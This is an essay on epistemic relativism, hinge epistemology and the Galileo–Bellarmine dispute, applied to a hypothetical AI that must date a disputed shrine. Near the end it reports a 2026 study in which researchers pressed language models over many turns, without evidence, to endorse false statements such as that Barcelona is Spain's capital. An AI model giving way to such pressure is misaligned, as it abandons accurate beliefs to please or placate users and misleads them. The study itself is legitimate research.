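Boghossian replies to the fourth step that each person is entitled to use the system he finds himself with, without first proving it correct. He calls this blind entitlement. Anyone who denied it would have to prove every principle before using any, and could never begin. A circular defence becomes worthless only once the person has a legitimate reason to doubt his system. Boghossian thinks that to have such a reason, the person would have to encounter an actual, coherent and fundamentally different system with a record impressive enough to raise the doubt, and that imagining clever aliens who reject logic would not be enough.

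The philosopher Ernest Sosa objected that a stubborn Bellarmine who had never doubted Revelation would be just as entitled to his system. Boghossian concedes part of this in *Replies to Wright, MacFarlane and Sosa* (2008). He accepts that what matters is whether a person has reason to doubt, even if stubbornness keeps him from doubting, and that people can be justified in believing mistaken principles. He thinks that if a truly impressive rival system did appear, the likely result would be a crippling scepticism about justification rather than relativism.

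Vanrie and Van Dyck find a gap in the reply, since relativists can agree that people may use the system they grew up with. Relativists deny that using it enables anyone to establish that it is absolutely correct, and blind entitlement does not show otherwise. The heritage board could therefore cite blind entitlement to explain why an AI may start from observation without first proving that observation is reliable. The first community could cite it too, at least until its members had reason to doubt their scripture. Whether the success of measurement gives them such a reason depends partly on how much weight their own norms give to that success.

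Boghossian also replies that Bellarmine's system is not fundamentally different from Galileo's. Bellarmine needed Observation, Induction and Deduction even to consult his Bible. If he also held Revelation as a fundamental principle, he would have needed a rule for when it conflicted with Observation. Boghossian supposes that his rule was to follow Observation in ordinary life and Revelation on the make-up of the heavens.

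Boghossian considers this rule arbitrary. He holds that anyone who applies different principles to two propositions must recognise a difference between them that affects how they can be known. Bellarmine trusted his eyes when he saw that the Moon was half full, so he could hardly claim that eyesight is no guide to the sky. On this reading, either his system was incoherent and therefore no serious rival, or he believed on ordinary evidence that the Bible was God's word, which would make his trust in revelation only a derived norm.

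MacFarlane objects that a system can contain conflicting principles. Each principle supports only a provisional verdict, and someone using the system weighs these verdicts to reach a final one. Ordinary thinking works the same way. Someone who sees a stick appear to bend in water dismisses the appearance because of what she knows about sticks, but a single clear sighting can also overturn a generalisation she has trusted for years. A system is incoherent only if its final verdicts conflict, so Bellarmine's could have been coherent even if Revelation and Observation often disagreed.

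Boghossian replies that MacFarlane misread him. He says he never thought that conflicting provisional verdicts made a system incoherent, and that he objected only to the arbitrary boundary between the Earth and the sky. That is a fair account of what he wrote, but it makes his case depend on whether Bellarmine drew such a boundary, and Boghossian did little historical research on that question.

MacFarlane also doubts that reflection alone can tell people how to balance the principles. How many black ravens a person must see before concluding that all ravens are black depends on what she already knows about the world. Boghossian replies that the rules for balancing evidence may be complicated but cannot rest on evidence, because people need those rules before they can learn anything from evidence. If he is right, Galileo and Bellarmine could in principle have worked out by reflection who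 was weighing the evidence correctly.

### What the two men disagreed about

Galileo and Bellarmine shared more than Boghossian's account suggests. Both believed that the Bible was true and that nothing true about nature could contradict it, so they took any apparent conflict to mean that someone had misread either the Bible or nature. Kusch, in *Epistemic Relativism and Pluralism*, lists ten points on which they agreed, including that Copernicus's theory predicted the movements of the planets very well and that nobody had yet demonstrated its truth. Kusch also points out that Galileo accepted the principle of Revelation, so the dispute cannot be explained by saying that only Bellarmine held it.

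Kusch describes the disagreement between Galileo and Bellarmine by sorting claims about nature into three groups. If somebody had demonstrated a claim, both men would have read a conflicting passage of the Bible figuratively. If nobody could ever demonstrate it, both would have deferred to the Bible. They disagreed about claims that nobody had yet demonstrated but somebody might. Galileo wanted the Church to wait before committing itself, while Bellarmine wanted it to keep the literal reading in the meantime. Kusch thinks Bellarmine probably also believed that nobody could ever demonstrate how the heavens are arranged.

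Vanrie and Van Dyck describe the disagreement using two rules for deciding between principles. Under the rule they call Prudence, observation and reasoning take precedence over an inspired reading of the Bible where demonstration is possible. Under Consensus, the inspired reading takes precedence in matters of faith. Galileo and Bellarmine broadly accepted both rules but disagreed about which one applied to the motion of the Earth.

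Bellarmine chose Consensus for a theological reason. The Council of Trent, a sixteenth-century assembly of the Church, had told Catholics to follow the early Church Fathers where they agreed on a matter of faith, and Bellarmine argued that everything in the Bible is a matter of faith because of who said it. In *Cardinal Bellarmine's Letter to Foscarini*, written in April 1615 to a friar who supported Galileo, he points out that Solomon described the Sun as rising and hurrying back to its place. He argues that Solomon's wisdom came from God, so Solomon was unlikely to contradict anything people could demonstrate. Bellarmine was content for astronomers to use the theory as a calculating device. He opens the letter, which Fordham University reproduces in part, by praising Galileo and the friar for speaking "hypothetically, and not absolutely".

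He also had an astronomical reason. The phases of Venus showed that Venus circles the Sun, which ruled out the traditional system of Ptolemy as astronomers then understood it. But the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe had proposed a system that predicted the same phases, in which the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles a stationary Earth. Many astronomers had long doubted that observation could ever identify the true system, because different models could fit the same observations.

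In his main defence of Copernicus, a letter of 1615 to the Grand Duchess Christina, Galileo wrote that new observations were showing Copernicus's position to be "truer and truer", but he did not deal with Tycho's system. Vanrie and Van Dyck consider this a bold new idea, that steady progress in a line of research is evidence that it is approaching the truth. Galileo could not support the idea by pointing to the power of astronomy, because that was what the two sides disagreed about. Bellarmine could not use his reading of Scripture to limit astronomy without assuming that the reading was correct. Galileo accused his opponents of begging the question, and they could have accused him of the same.

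Near the end of the letter, translated as *Letter to Paolo A. Foscarini, on Galileo's Claim in favor of Heliocentrism*, Bellarmine compares the Earth with a ship. A passenger who sees the shore move away corrects the mistake because he can see that the ship is moving. But nobody needs to correct the impression that the Sun moves, he says, because everyone "clearly experiences that the earth stands still". Bellarmine thought observation and revelation both supported him. Galileo had to explain why what everyone saw was misleading, and he didn't publish his full explanation until 1632.

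The history therefore undermines Boghossian's charge that Bellarmine drew an arbitrary line between the Earth and the sky. Vanrie and Van Dyck draw the much stronger conclusion that Galileo and Bellarmine followed equally rational procedures, and that no fact made either procedure the right one. They expect readers to object that later astronomy proved Galileo right. They answer that astronomers gathered the later evidence by following Galileo's procedure, so Bellarmine could have rejected it without contradicting himself.

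This stronger conclusion is less secure. Bellarmine wrote that "in case of doubt one must not abandon the Holy Scripture". This rule covers only cases of doubt, and he accepted that a real demonstration would require a new reading of the Bible. In the 1720s James Bradley discovered that the stars shift slightly each year, as they should if the Earth moves and the speed of light is finite. By 1835 the Church had dropped Copernicus's book from its list of forbidden works. Bellarmine might still have insisted that no such evidence amounted to a demonstration, but it is at least as natural to say that he set a very high threshold for evidence and that astronomers later met it.

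The first community could take a position like his. Its members might accept radiocarbon dates for every other building, and accept that scripture needs a new reading when the old one is demonstrated to be false, but regard the life of their founding teacher as a matter of faith. The AI would be wrong to call this arbitrary merely because they trust laboratories on other questions. It could reasonably ask what they would count as a demonstration, and whether their answer was the same before the excavation.

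### A more careful relativism

*Epistemic Relativism, Scepticism, Pluralism* (Kusch, 2016) defends a relativism whose central claim is that nobody can show neutrally, without begging the question, that one system of epistemic norms is superior to all the others. This is a weaker claim than "anything goes", which is what Rorty's opponents often take relativism to mean. A relativist of Kusch's kind can still criticise some systems and can accept that all human beings share a core of abilities and beliefs. However, this relativist holds that the shared core and sensory input together do not fully determine what people come to believe.

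Such a relativist may seem to have no reason to trust her own beliefs, and so to be a sceptic, because she thinks her system is no better than any other. Kusch answers that she can take two perspectives. As an ordinary inquirer, she uses the norms she grew up with. They seem right to her, and Kusch thinks this gives her some justification for relying on them, just as seeing what looks like a lake gives her some justification for believing that there is one. As an observer of inquiry, somewhat like an anthropologist, she notices that other norms would have seemed right if she had been brought up differently, but this does not oblige her to adopt them.

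Kusch admits that the two perspectives can give different answers to one question, and says the relativist must then use judgement and find a compromise. Individuals may be able to accept that, but it is harder for an AI arbiter. It would report as an inquirer that the wall is 700 years old, and as an observer that other people's norms support 1,200. The heritage board needs a single date, and averaging the two would give 950 years, which neither community believes and no evidence supports.

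Testing each system's results might offer a way out of relativism, and Howard Sankey suggests doing this for the poison oracle of the Azande, a people of Central Africa. The Azande traditionally gave poison to a chicken while asking a yes-or-no question and took the answer from whether the chicken lived. Sankey expects that the oracle would do badly at predicting, for example, the next day's weather. Kusch replies that the Azande also use the oracle to resolve quarrels. If someone feels slighted and accuses a neighbour of witchcraft, and the neighbour apologises after the oracle's answer is yes, the oracle has worked for that purpose. People with other purposes would choose other tests, so Kusch doubts that any test is neutral.

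The reply is convincing where people want different things from a practice, but weaker where they are asking the same question. Both communities say they want to know when the wall was built, and a ritual that reconciled them would not establish the date. They may still disagree about how to recognise a correct date, but their shared question rules out many of the alternative purposes Kusch relies on.

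### The charge that relativism refutes itself

The oldest objection to relativism is that it undermines itself. If a relativist says that her claim that justification is always relative is justified absolutely, she has given a counterexample to her own view. If she says that it is justified only by her norms, she has given an opponent with different norms no reason to accept it. Tartaglia makes a related objection in *Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature*, an essay on Rorty's book of the same name, arguing that Rorty's conclusion that there is no objective truth undermines the strategy Rorty used to argue for it.

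The relativist who gives the second answer does not contradict herself, but she can no longer say that absolutists are mistaken, except by norms they may not share.

The philosopher Crispin Wright finds a further difficulty in explaining what it means to accept a standard. Boghossian had defined relativism partly as the view that "the evidence justifies this belief" should be understood as "according to the system I accept, the evidence justifies this belief". Wright (2008), in *Fear of relativism?*, calls this definition unworkable. An atheist can correctly report that a church's norms support a belief without thinking that the belief has any support, so a report about a system differs from a judgement made by using it. Wright therefore considers a relativist who says that the judgement itself is true, but only relative to a set of standards.

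The standards are general statements, such as "radiocarbon measurements justify beliefs about the age of charcoal". Wright asks what makes such a statement true. If it is true only relative to further standards, the same question arises about those. If it is true relative to itself, every standard counts as true, since each one entails itself. The relativist can answer that it is true relative to the standards a person actually accepts. But suppose a member of the first community is considering the statement about radiocarbon for the first time, and her present standards neither include nor support it. It is then not true relative to her standards, yet the relativist wants to say that she is free to accept it as true. Wright concludes that the relativist needs another notion of truth for the standards, and that this notion would make relative truth unnecessary.

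More modest relativists can avoid these problems by admitting that a few things hold absolutely. Boghossian gives the example of "When in Rome, do as the Romans do", a single rule of etiquette that applies to everyone but requires different behavior in different places. Similarly, someone could hold as an absolute truth that what a person is justified in believing depends on where she starts. Vanrie and Van Dyck would be satisfied with such a view, and suggest that relativists could treat it as absolutely true that some ways of proceeding are equally valid.

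The charge of self-refutation therefore succeeds mainly against people who deny that anything is justified absolutely. Kusch agrees that relativists need a separate answer to it but leaves that answer for another paper. The modest version survives the charge, but its defenders still have to show that the standards in a given dispute really are equally good. Boghossian doubts that they can. He thinks that once someone admits there are some absolute truths about justification, the usual ways of discovering them will not show that a person's starting point settles everything.

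### Different starting points in numbers

Probability theory gives the modest version a precise form. A subjective Bayesian holds that people may begin with almost any degrees of belief, called priors, as long as these obey the laws of probability and people use Bayes' rule to update them on new evidence. MacFarlane suggests that Bellarmine gave a very high prior to the literal truth of the Bible, as he understood it. Bellarmine would then have needed stronger evidence than Galileo did to change his mind, and each man could have been justified given his starting point.

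Suppose one person gives the claim that the Earth moves a prior of 50 per cent and another gives it 1 per cent. Astronomers then make an observation that is 20 times more likely if the Earth moves than if it does not. By Bayes' rule, each person multiplies their odds by 20. The first person's odds go from 1:1 to 20:1, which is a probability of 20/21, or about 95 per cent. The second person's odds go from 1:99 to 20:99, which is a probability of 20/119, or about 17 per cent. The gap between them has grown from 49 to 78 percentage points, but further independent observations of equal strength make their probabilities converge.

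| Observations so far | Prior of 50% | Prior of 1% | Prior of 1%, observations given no weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 1% | 1% |
| One | 95% | 17% | 1% |
| Two | 99.8% | 80% | 1% |
| Three | 99.99% | 98.8% | 1% |

The last column describes someone who does not count the observations as evidence, because she thinks they are equally likely whether or not the Earth moves. She multiplies her odds by 1 after each observation, so a thousand of them would leave her at 1 per cent. Someone who thought a demon was planting false signs of a moving Earth might multiply by one half, and would become more confident that the Earth stands still with each new observation.

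Boghossian objects that subjective Bayesianism is far too permissive, since people could start with any prior they liked and the craziest beliefs would count as justified. The objection has force, but shared evidence limits the problem. A person who began at one in a million would reach about 76 per cent after five observations of the same strength, but someone who began at exactly zero would stay there, because zero multiplied by anything is zero. Five independent observations of that strength may also take centuries to collect, as they might have in astronomy.

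The same method clarifies what the telescope had shown by 1615. Suppose an astronomer had given Ptolemy's system a probability of 60 per cent, Tycho's 30 and Copernicus's 10. The phases of Venus rule out Ptolemy's system. The other two keep their ratio of three to one, so Tycho's rises to 75 per cent and Copernicus's to 25. The phases were therefore some evidence that the Earth moves, since only Copernicus's system says it does. But Tycho's system is still three times as probable, and seeing the phases again every year would not change that, because both systems predict them.

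On these numbers, Bellarmine was right that the phases did not settle the question. If he thought they gave Copernicus no support at all, as Vanrie and Van Dyck's account implies, he was right about that only if he had already given up Ptolemy's system. Galileo was right that more evidence might come, but he had not shown that Copernicus's system was more probable.

The calculation also separates two kinds of dispute. Differences in priors can disappear with enough independent evidence, provided nobody starts with a prior of zero and everyone roughly agrees how likely each observation would be on each hypothesis. Differences over what counts as evidence may persist, because the parties disagree about those likelihoods. A member of the first community who gives the 700-year date a prior of 1 per cent may change her mind after two or three good measurements. If she thinks that measurements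 cannot bear on a date God has revealed, more samples will make no difference, and the AI would have to discuss that belief with her.

### An AI that regards no norm as better than another

A group of AI researchers, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, cite Rorty and take a view close to his. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) ask how people and AI systems can act appropriately in different communities. They describe epistemic norms, including the rules of logical argument, as social norms that vary with context, change over time and depend on approval and disapproval. They write that a society may accept only scripture as a way of knowing something at one time, and only professional research at another. They "resist ways of talking" that suggest any epistemic norm is better than another from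 a "view from nowhere", meaning a standpoint outside every community.

They do offer two ways of judging answers. A reason justifies a claim for a group if the group's norms accept it as a justification. And if a community has a goal, people can judge its norms by how well they serve that goal. Their main example is forecasting, where people predict more accurately when they practise techniques such as expressing their beliefs as probabilities and revising them when new data arrive.

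An AI built on these ideas could still call many answers wrong. If a scholar in the first community misread a numeral in the scripture and announced that the shrine was 1,300 years old, the AI could correct him by the community's own norms. If a villager predicted a flood for Tuesday and the river stayed low, it could say the prediction was wrong, because everyone in the valley can see the river, whatever else they believe. If the predictions kept failing, it could add that the villager's method was a poor one for anyone who wanted to know about floods.

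The date of the shrine is a harder case. The AI could grade methods by how often they find the right date, but it would first need a way to tell which dates are right. Inscriptions would provide one for people on both sides who trust them. To a believer who ranks revelation above any inscription, the AI could say that the scripture's date is wrong by the norms of archaeology, but she already knows that. It could also say, as an ordinary inquirer and as Kusch's relativist would, that by its own estimate the scripture's date is false. The two statements are consistent, because the claim about norms does not imply that the wall was first built at two different times. But if she asked why she should prefer the norms behind that estimate, the AI could only name a goal that they serve.

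Leibo and colleagues would probably not be troubled by the charge of self-refutation, because they say that people can judge a theory only by its usefulness, and they offer their own on those terms. But usefulness depends on the goal. Throughout their paper they ask how people can live together, and an AI with that aim might look for whichever date would cause the least trouble in the valley. The legal aim is to establish who built the shrine, which could produce a different answer. Even people who accept the same goal may disagree about what meets it. Leibo and colleagues cite a study in which many groups agreed that chatbots should put factuality first, and they suspect that the same groups would have disagreed about which statements are facts.

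Somebody would therefore have to tell such an AI which goal to serve before it could reject the scripture's date. If the heritage board chose the goal of matching the archaeological record, the AI could call the date wrong. The first community would then object to the board's choice, and under the AI's theory of norms, the board could reply only that the choice was useful.

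## Commitments that inquiry takes for granted

The board would have a stronger reply if some norms were necessary for any inquiry, and so were not a matter of choice. Ludwig Wittgenstein explored this idea in *On Certainty*, published in 1969 from notes he wrote between 1949 and his death in 1951. He discussed the philosopher G. E. Moore, who had tried to answer sceptics by holding up his hands and saying that he knew they were there. Wittgenstein agreed that Moore could be certain he had hands, but Moore had no evidence for this that was more certain than the fact itself. If Moore had looked and failed to see his hands, he would have had as much reason to doubt his eyes as his hands.

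A hinge commitment is something that inquiry takes for granted and that people do not hold because of evidence. The name comes from Wittgenstein's comparison with a door: "If I want the door to turn, the hinges must stay put." A technician dating the shrine's charcoal can ask whether the sample is contaminated or the machine is faulty. While she checks, she takes for granted that the figures on her screen don't change when she looks away, and she could check that only by trusting something else.

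Wittgenstein thought that people leave some things unchecked for reasons other than a lack of time. Bertrand Russell once imagined that the world began five minutes ago, complete with fossils, old buildings and false memories. Fossils and charcoal cannot count against this hypothesis, because they would look the same if it were true. They are evidence about the age of a particular thing only for people who already take for granted that the Earth has a long past.

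Children rarely learn these commitments as separate lessons. A child who hears that somebody climbed a mountain many years ago "swallows", in Wittgenstein's word, the consequence that the mountain was already there, along with the story.

### Telling a hinge from a strong belief

A belief is a hinge because of the part it plays in shared practices of inquiry, not just because people are certain of it. Coliva (2025), in *Deep disagreements and the genealogical challenge*, counts "Human beings have never been on Mars" as a hinge but not "My mother loves me", no matter how convinced a person is of the second or how much evidence she has for it. If someone produced a photograph of a person on Mars, people would look for signs that it was faked, whereas a mother's behaviour can count as evidence for or against her love.

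The same sentence can also be a hinge in one situation and not in another. Pritchard (2021), in *Wittgensteinian Hinge Epistemology and Deep Disagreement*, gives two examples. Most people never check whether they have hands, but a patient waking in hospital after a serious car accident might look to find out. Similarly, hardly anyone today wonders whether they have been to the Moon, but if such trips became common, people might wonder, just as Pritchard might wonder whether he ever passed through Norwich on a childhood family holiday.

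One of Wittgenstein's own examples shows that a hinge can be overturned. In his notes, he took it for granted that nobody could get to the Moon, and wrote of people who believed otherwise that "they are wrong and we know it". Astronauts landed there 18 years after he died.

Crispin Wright offers a more exact test in *On Epistemic Entitlement (II)* (2014). He defines a cognitive project as a question together with a procedure for answering it. An authenticity-condition of the project is anything a person could not doubt without also doubting the procedure or the significance of its result, whatever the result. If she judges a wall's colour by looking at it, one such condition is that no red lamp is shining on it. That condition concerns a single wall, whereas hinges are conditions that a great many projects share, such as that nature is fairly regular or that the traces people find today come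 from a real past.

The words "whatever that result turned out to be" matter in the shrine case because a believer who is certain that the wall is 1,200 years old will distrust a laboratory that reports 700 years, but would have accepted a report of 1,200. Her belief about the date is therefore a firm opinion about the answer, not an authenticity-condition of radiocarbon dating. But if she doubted that the scripture comes from God, she would have to doubt her community's whole way of learning about the past from the text, whatever date the text gave. Her belief that it comes from God is therefore a much better candidate for a hinge.

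By Wright's test, only part of the empiricist standard counts as a hinge. The technician has to trust her eyes, her memory and the regularity of nature, but she does not have to assume that revelation deserves no weight. She could believe that God sometimes reveals dates and still rely on her measurement. She does have to assume that no god has tampered with the charcoal, but most believers assume that too when they accept a laboratory's results. Arguing that hinges need no evidence can therefore protect the AI's trust in observation and induction, but not its exclusion of revelation.

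### Trust without evidence

Sceptics argue that nobody can obtain evidence for the most general hinges, since any evidence would count only if the hinge were already in place. In an earlier paper, Wright (2004), in *Warrant for Nothing (and Foundations for Free)?*, largely accepts this but finds a gap in what follows. The argument shows that people lack evidence for hinges, and they might still have a warrant of another kind. He calls a warrant that requires no evidence an entitlement. On his main proposal, a person is entitled to a presupposition of her inquiry if it meets two conditions:

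1. She has no sufficient reason to believe that it is false.
2. Any attempt to justify it would rely on further presuppositions that were no more secure, and so on without end.

Suppose she counts the books on a shelf and gets 26. She has presupposed that her eyes and memory were working and that no books were popping in and out of existence. She could have her eyes tested, but she would need to trust them to read the optician's report. Wright concludes that responsible inquiry cannot require people to check every presupposition, and that they may trust the unchecked ones if the inquiry is valuable enough. The trust has to be real, because someone undecided about her eyes could not rationally believe what she saw.

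Wright also considers Hans Reichenbach's argument for induction. Robinson Crusoe is starving, and the only food on his island is strange fruit that may be poisonous. He should eat it, because it might save him and can't harm him more than starving would. Similarly, if nature is regular, induction is the best way to discover how, and if it is not, no other method will do better. Wright points out that the last step is open to doubt, because there could be irregular worlds in which some other method predicts more successfully, and a believer might say that prophecy is such a method.

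Duncan Pritchard and Carrie Jenkins object that this gives people a practical reason to act as if their senses were reliable, but no reason to think that they are. Wright replies that a practical reason is one that depends on a person's goals, so a practical reason that serves the goal of believing truths is also an epistemic reason. He admits that this leaves some discomfort. If a demon promised to teach someone powerful new mathematical methods if she first believed an unproved conjecture, the belief would help her learn more truths, but something would still seem wrong with it.

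Another worry is that if a hinge is insecure, so is everything that rests on it. The laboratory's date can be right only if the world existed 700 years ago, so someone who was 60 per cent confident that it did could not rationally be more than 60 per cent confident of the date. Moretti and Wright (2022), in *Epistemic entitlement, epistemic risk and leaching*, state the problem in terms of probability and offer two replies, whereas *Epistemic entitlement and the leaching problem* argues that the problem remains. *On Epistemic Alchemy* raises the opposite objection, that people could too easily turn mere entitlement into justified belief, which would resemble Roxanne's bootstrapping with her fuel gauge.

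The most important objection for the shrine is that entitlement is too easy to claim. Wright imagines someone who predicts the winners of horse races by rolling a pair of dice for each horse. Her method presupposes that dice can predict races, and she might claim to be entitled to presuppose this. Wright answers that the presupposition fails his second condition, because anyone can check the dice's predictions against the race results, using methods that were more secure to begin with.

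We can't give that answer when we have nothing more secure to test a method against. Wright discusses a supposed faculty for learning about other possible worlds, whose results nobody could check against the facts. He allows that people may be entitled to trust their basic judgements about what is possible, but not that this entitles them to any particular theory of what possible worlds are. By the same reasoning, a believer might be entitled to trust her sense that God forgives her, since no observation could test it, without being entitled to a detailed doctrine about God.

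If scripture gives a date for a wall, that claim is closer to Wright's dice example, because charcoal and inscriptions can test it. The comparison holds only if the believer agrees that her eyesight was more secure than her scripture to begin with. If neither was more secure, Wright's remarks about the dice imply that everyone should suspend judgement. But she needs her eyesight to read the scripture, so she would find it hard to argue that the two are equally secure.

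### Assumptions that make up rationality

Annalisa Coliva thinks that some hinges need no warrant, because accepting them is part of being rational. Her main example is "There are physical objects". People constantly form, check and give up beliefs based on what they perceive. Someone who says that a sheet of paper is still in a closed drawer assumes that paper exists when nobody perceives it. Without that assumption, experiences would not be evidence about objects. On Coliva's account, rationality covers both the beliefs that people can justify and the assumptions that make justification possible.

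Coliva gives this status to only a few hinges, which she calls *de jure*. Others are *de facto* hinges, such as "The Earth orbits the Sun". Astronomers once needed a great deal of evidence to accept it, but now they take it for granted and would dismiss an observation that seemed to contradict it. She calls "God exists" a nurtured hinge. People can reason perfectly well without it, but it makes a whole area of discourse possible, because only people who accept it can treat the Bible as God's word and argue about whether God is triune.

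A religious community therefore cannot defend its central belief the way Coliva defends the assumption that physical objects exist. Its members might reply that she has merely reserved the word "rationality" for practices everyone shares, and that a universal assumption can still be false. She would probably agree with the second point, since her theory does not aim to show that hinges are true. Neither point makes revelation part of a universal practice.

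Her treatment of religion helps the empiricist less than it first appears to. She argues that evidence from scripture, or from a feeling of being loved by God, persuades only people who already accept that God exists. But an atheist who attributes such feelings entirely to psychology also begs the question, and even an agnostic declines to use evidence that the believer considers good. A general rule that revelation deserves no weight seems to beg the question too. Her theory describes that rule as part of an outlook but doesn't show that everyone must share the outlook.

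She does not extend this protection to every claim in a scripture. She classifies "God created the Earth in less than seven days" as a former *de facto* hinge that overwhelming evidence has overturned, and thinks Wittgenstein was wrong to treat creationism as a matter on which reasonable people might differ. A scripture's date for a building surely belongs in the same class, although one set of charcoal samples is far from overwhelming evidence. The believer could object that this classification already favors measurement over scripture.

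### One conviction in many forms

Pritchard holds that hinges are arational, meaning that reasons do not apply to them, so they are neither rational nor irrational. On his reading of Wittgenstein, people are completely certain of their hinges, do not choose them, seldom put them into words and do not change them in direct response to argument. A philosophy student can become convinced that she has no rational basis for believing that she has hands, but she will go on picking up her cup.

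Pritchard thinks that all hinges, from a person's own name to the age of the Earth, express the conviction that we are not radically and fundamentally mistaken in our beliefs. He calls this conviction the *über* hinge. The form it takes depends on what else a person believes. Someone who grew up in China will be certain that she is speaking Chinese, while someone who grew up in England will be certain that she is speaking English. A patient in hospital after an accident can doubt that she has hands without doubting everything else, because the accident has changed her other beliefs.

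Pritchard traces the idea to John Henry Newman, a nineteenth-century theologian. Newman conceded that religious belief has core commitments that reasons do not support, but he argued that this is no defect because all belief has them. Pritchard calls his own version quasi-fideism. A fideist holds that faith needs no support from reason. A quasi-fideist says this only of the most basic religious convictions, so believers can still give reasons for and against their other religious beliefs. The quasi-fideist also holds that unbelievers depend on groundless convictions too.

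Quasi-fideism is a parity argument, but unlike Alston's and Plantinga's, it offers no positive justification for the basic religious convictions. It can defend a member of the first community who is certain that God exists, but it is less clear that it can defend her certainty about the wall. She could change the wall's date by 500 years without thinking that she had been radically mistaken about everything, unless her other beliefs depended heavily on that date.

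Pritchard's theory describes the empiricist's trust in observation and perhaps excuses it, since nobody can be at fault for lacking grounds that nobody could have, but it does not justify that trust. Ranalli doubts that people could live with this description once they accepted it. In one example, Jill grew up in a fundamentalist commune and Jane in a community of atheist scientists. They become friends at university, read Pritchard and agree with him. Jill now says that God created the Earth but that she has no rational basis for thinking so, and Jane says that he did not but that she has no rational basis for thinking so either. Each sounds as if she ought to give up her conviction. Pritchard could reply that they will be no more able to do so than the student was to doubt her hands. That is plausible for the belief that one has hands, but less so for religious beliefs, which people do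 sometimes give up.

| Theory | Trusting observation and induction | Giving revelation no weight | Could a religious community claim the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entitlement | Justifies it, without evidence | Gives it no support | Yes, where nothing more secure can test the revelation, which is doubtful for dates |
| Assumptions that make up rationality | Justifies it as part of being rational, without showing that it leads to truth | Describes it as part of one outlook | No, because people can reason without religious assumptions |
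| One conviction in many forms | Describes it and perhaps excuses it | Describes it and perhaps excuses it | Yes, for its most basic convictions |

### Whether reasons can still settle the dispute

If hinges make reasons possible, two people with different hinges may have no reasons to offer each other. Wittgenstein wrote that "at the end of reasons comes persuasion", and gave the example of missionaries converting people. Philosophers call such a dispute a deep disagreement, and some conclude that the parties can never resolve it rationally.

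Ranalli argues that whether a disagreement over hinges can be rationally resolved depends on the theory of hinges and on what "resolve" means. The parties resolve it rationally if there is one attitude that both ought to take and they both take it. They can respond rationally without resolving it if each takes the attitude that is right for her and they still disagree. On Pritchard's theory even a rational response seems impossible, because no attitude to a hinge is rational or irrational.

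Entitlement leaves more room for reasons to change one's mind. Ranalli imagines a woman on an isolated island who trusts that spirits live in the forest. Much of what her community investigates depends on this, and she has looked for contrary evidence and found none. She meets a woman from an equally isolated secular community who trusts that there are no spirits and has been just as careful. Ranalli thinks both were entitled to their trust and may keep it after they meet. But if the island's elders admitted that they had only been pretending about the spirits for the children's benefit, the islander would lose her entitlement and have a reason to change her mind that did not depend on the other woman's hinges.

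Pritchard denies that his theory makes disputes hopeless. He argues that people who could not agree on a vast number of things would not understand each other, so the parties to any real dispute share far more hinges than they contest. Arguing directly against a hinge will not change it, but hinges depend on a person's other beliefs, which respond to reasons in the normal way. If enough of those beliefs change, the hinge will change too, as the conviction about the Moon did. Either party may change, and it may take years.

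For the first community, this would mean setting aside the scripture's divine origin and discussing, for example, how copyists make mistakes or why neighbouring buildings yield the dates they do. The approach seems sensible, but although the communities have a great deal in common, what they share may not bear on the disputed hinge. Two people can agree about hands, mountains and arithmetic without agreeing on anything that counts for or against revelation. Pritchard has shown that his theory doesn't rule out a rational change of mind, but not that one is always available.

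He also needs to explain why the last step is rational. If a believer revises a hundred ordinary beliefs for good reasons and then finds that her hinge has shifted, those revisions were rational, but on his theory the new hinge is no more rational than the old one.

In *Deep Disagreement, Hinge Commitments, and Intellectual Humility*, Johnson recommends that people who cannot be argued out of a hinge hold it with humility, rather than conclude that they should dismiss everyone who disagrees. Johnson suggests that this humility can help the parties make progress even where arguments cannot. This is easier to recommend to the two communities than to the AI, because the AI has to give the board a date.

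### Believing something because of one's upbringing

A member of the first community could tell an archaeologist, "You trust laboratories only because your teachers did," and the archaeologist could say much the same about the other's trust in scripture. John Stuart Mill made the general point in 1859, when he observed that the causes that make someone a churchman in London would have made him a Buddhist in Peking.

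If the charge applies to everything people learn from others, it also counts against rational beliefs. Most people believe Pythagoras's theorem only because a teacher told them, and few could prove it. Coliva argues that their belief is still rational because a proof exists and they rely on people who have it. The same is true of the belief that smoking causes cancer. A person can also hold a false belief through no fault of her own because of when she was born, as Wittgenstein did about the Moon.

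Coliva thinks the charge undermines a hinge only when a person's reasons for it are circular, or no stronger than other people's reasons for an incompatible one. In that case, upbringing explains why the person holds that hinge and not the other, and nothing else they can cite explains it better. She thinks this is true of "God exists" and of its denial, but not of "There are physical objects", which everyone needs whatever their upbringing.

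A simpler version of the charge resembles the objection that a gauge stuck on "full" would also have passed Roxanne's test. If the first community would have taught its children that the shrine is 1,200 years old whatever its real age, then their belief is no evidence of its age. The community would need to point to something that depended on the real age, such as a report from people who watched the builders. The archaeologist can point to the carbon-14 in the charcoal. But she can't give a similar answer about her refusal to count revelation as evidence, which she may well have picked up at university, just as the believer picked up her faith at home.

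An AI can be accused of following the empiricist standard only because a developer trained it to. That is true, and a developer could train another model to put scripture first. But as with Pythagoras's theorem, the origin of the standard doesn't settle whether there are good reasons for it. The AI could cite radiocarbon dating's good record on buildings whose dates both communities accept. Training also differs from a child's upbringing because a company decided how to train the model, whereas nobody designed the culture of the valley. This matters to the person who loses the case, who can ask the company for an explanation.

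### Whether language models have hinges

A model could answer the charge badly by correctly admitting that its confidence comes from training, then wrongly inferring that it has no reason to prefer its own view. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, found models making this mistake about much simpler matters than revelation.

The researchers chose five propositions: that 2 + 2 = 4, that the Earth is not flat, that evolution is true, that astronauts landed on the Moon and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. They distinguish between how certain a belief is, how much else depends on it and whether it helps determine what counts as evidence. They consider only the arithmetic foundational in the strictest sense. They included the fact about Madrid because people are sure of it but comparatively little else depends on it.

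Researchers tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek in October 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, and eight successors in February 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each conversation began with the model rejecting a false statement, such as that Barcelona is the capital of Spain. Over as many as 20 turns, the researchers then appealed to the model's relationship with the user, questioned whether it could know anything, turned its earlier concessions against it and criticised its way of arguing. They never offered evidence for the false statement. They counted a model as giving way if it endorsed the statement or openly suspended judgement, but not if it only admitted that it was not certain.

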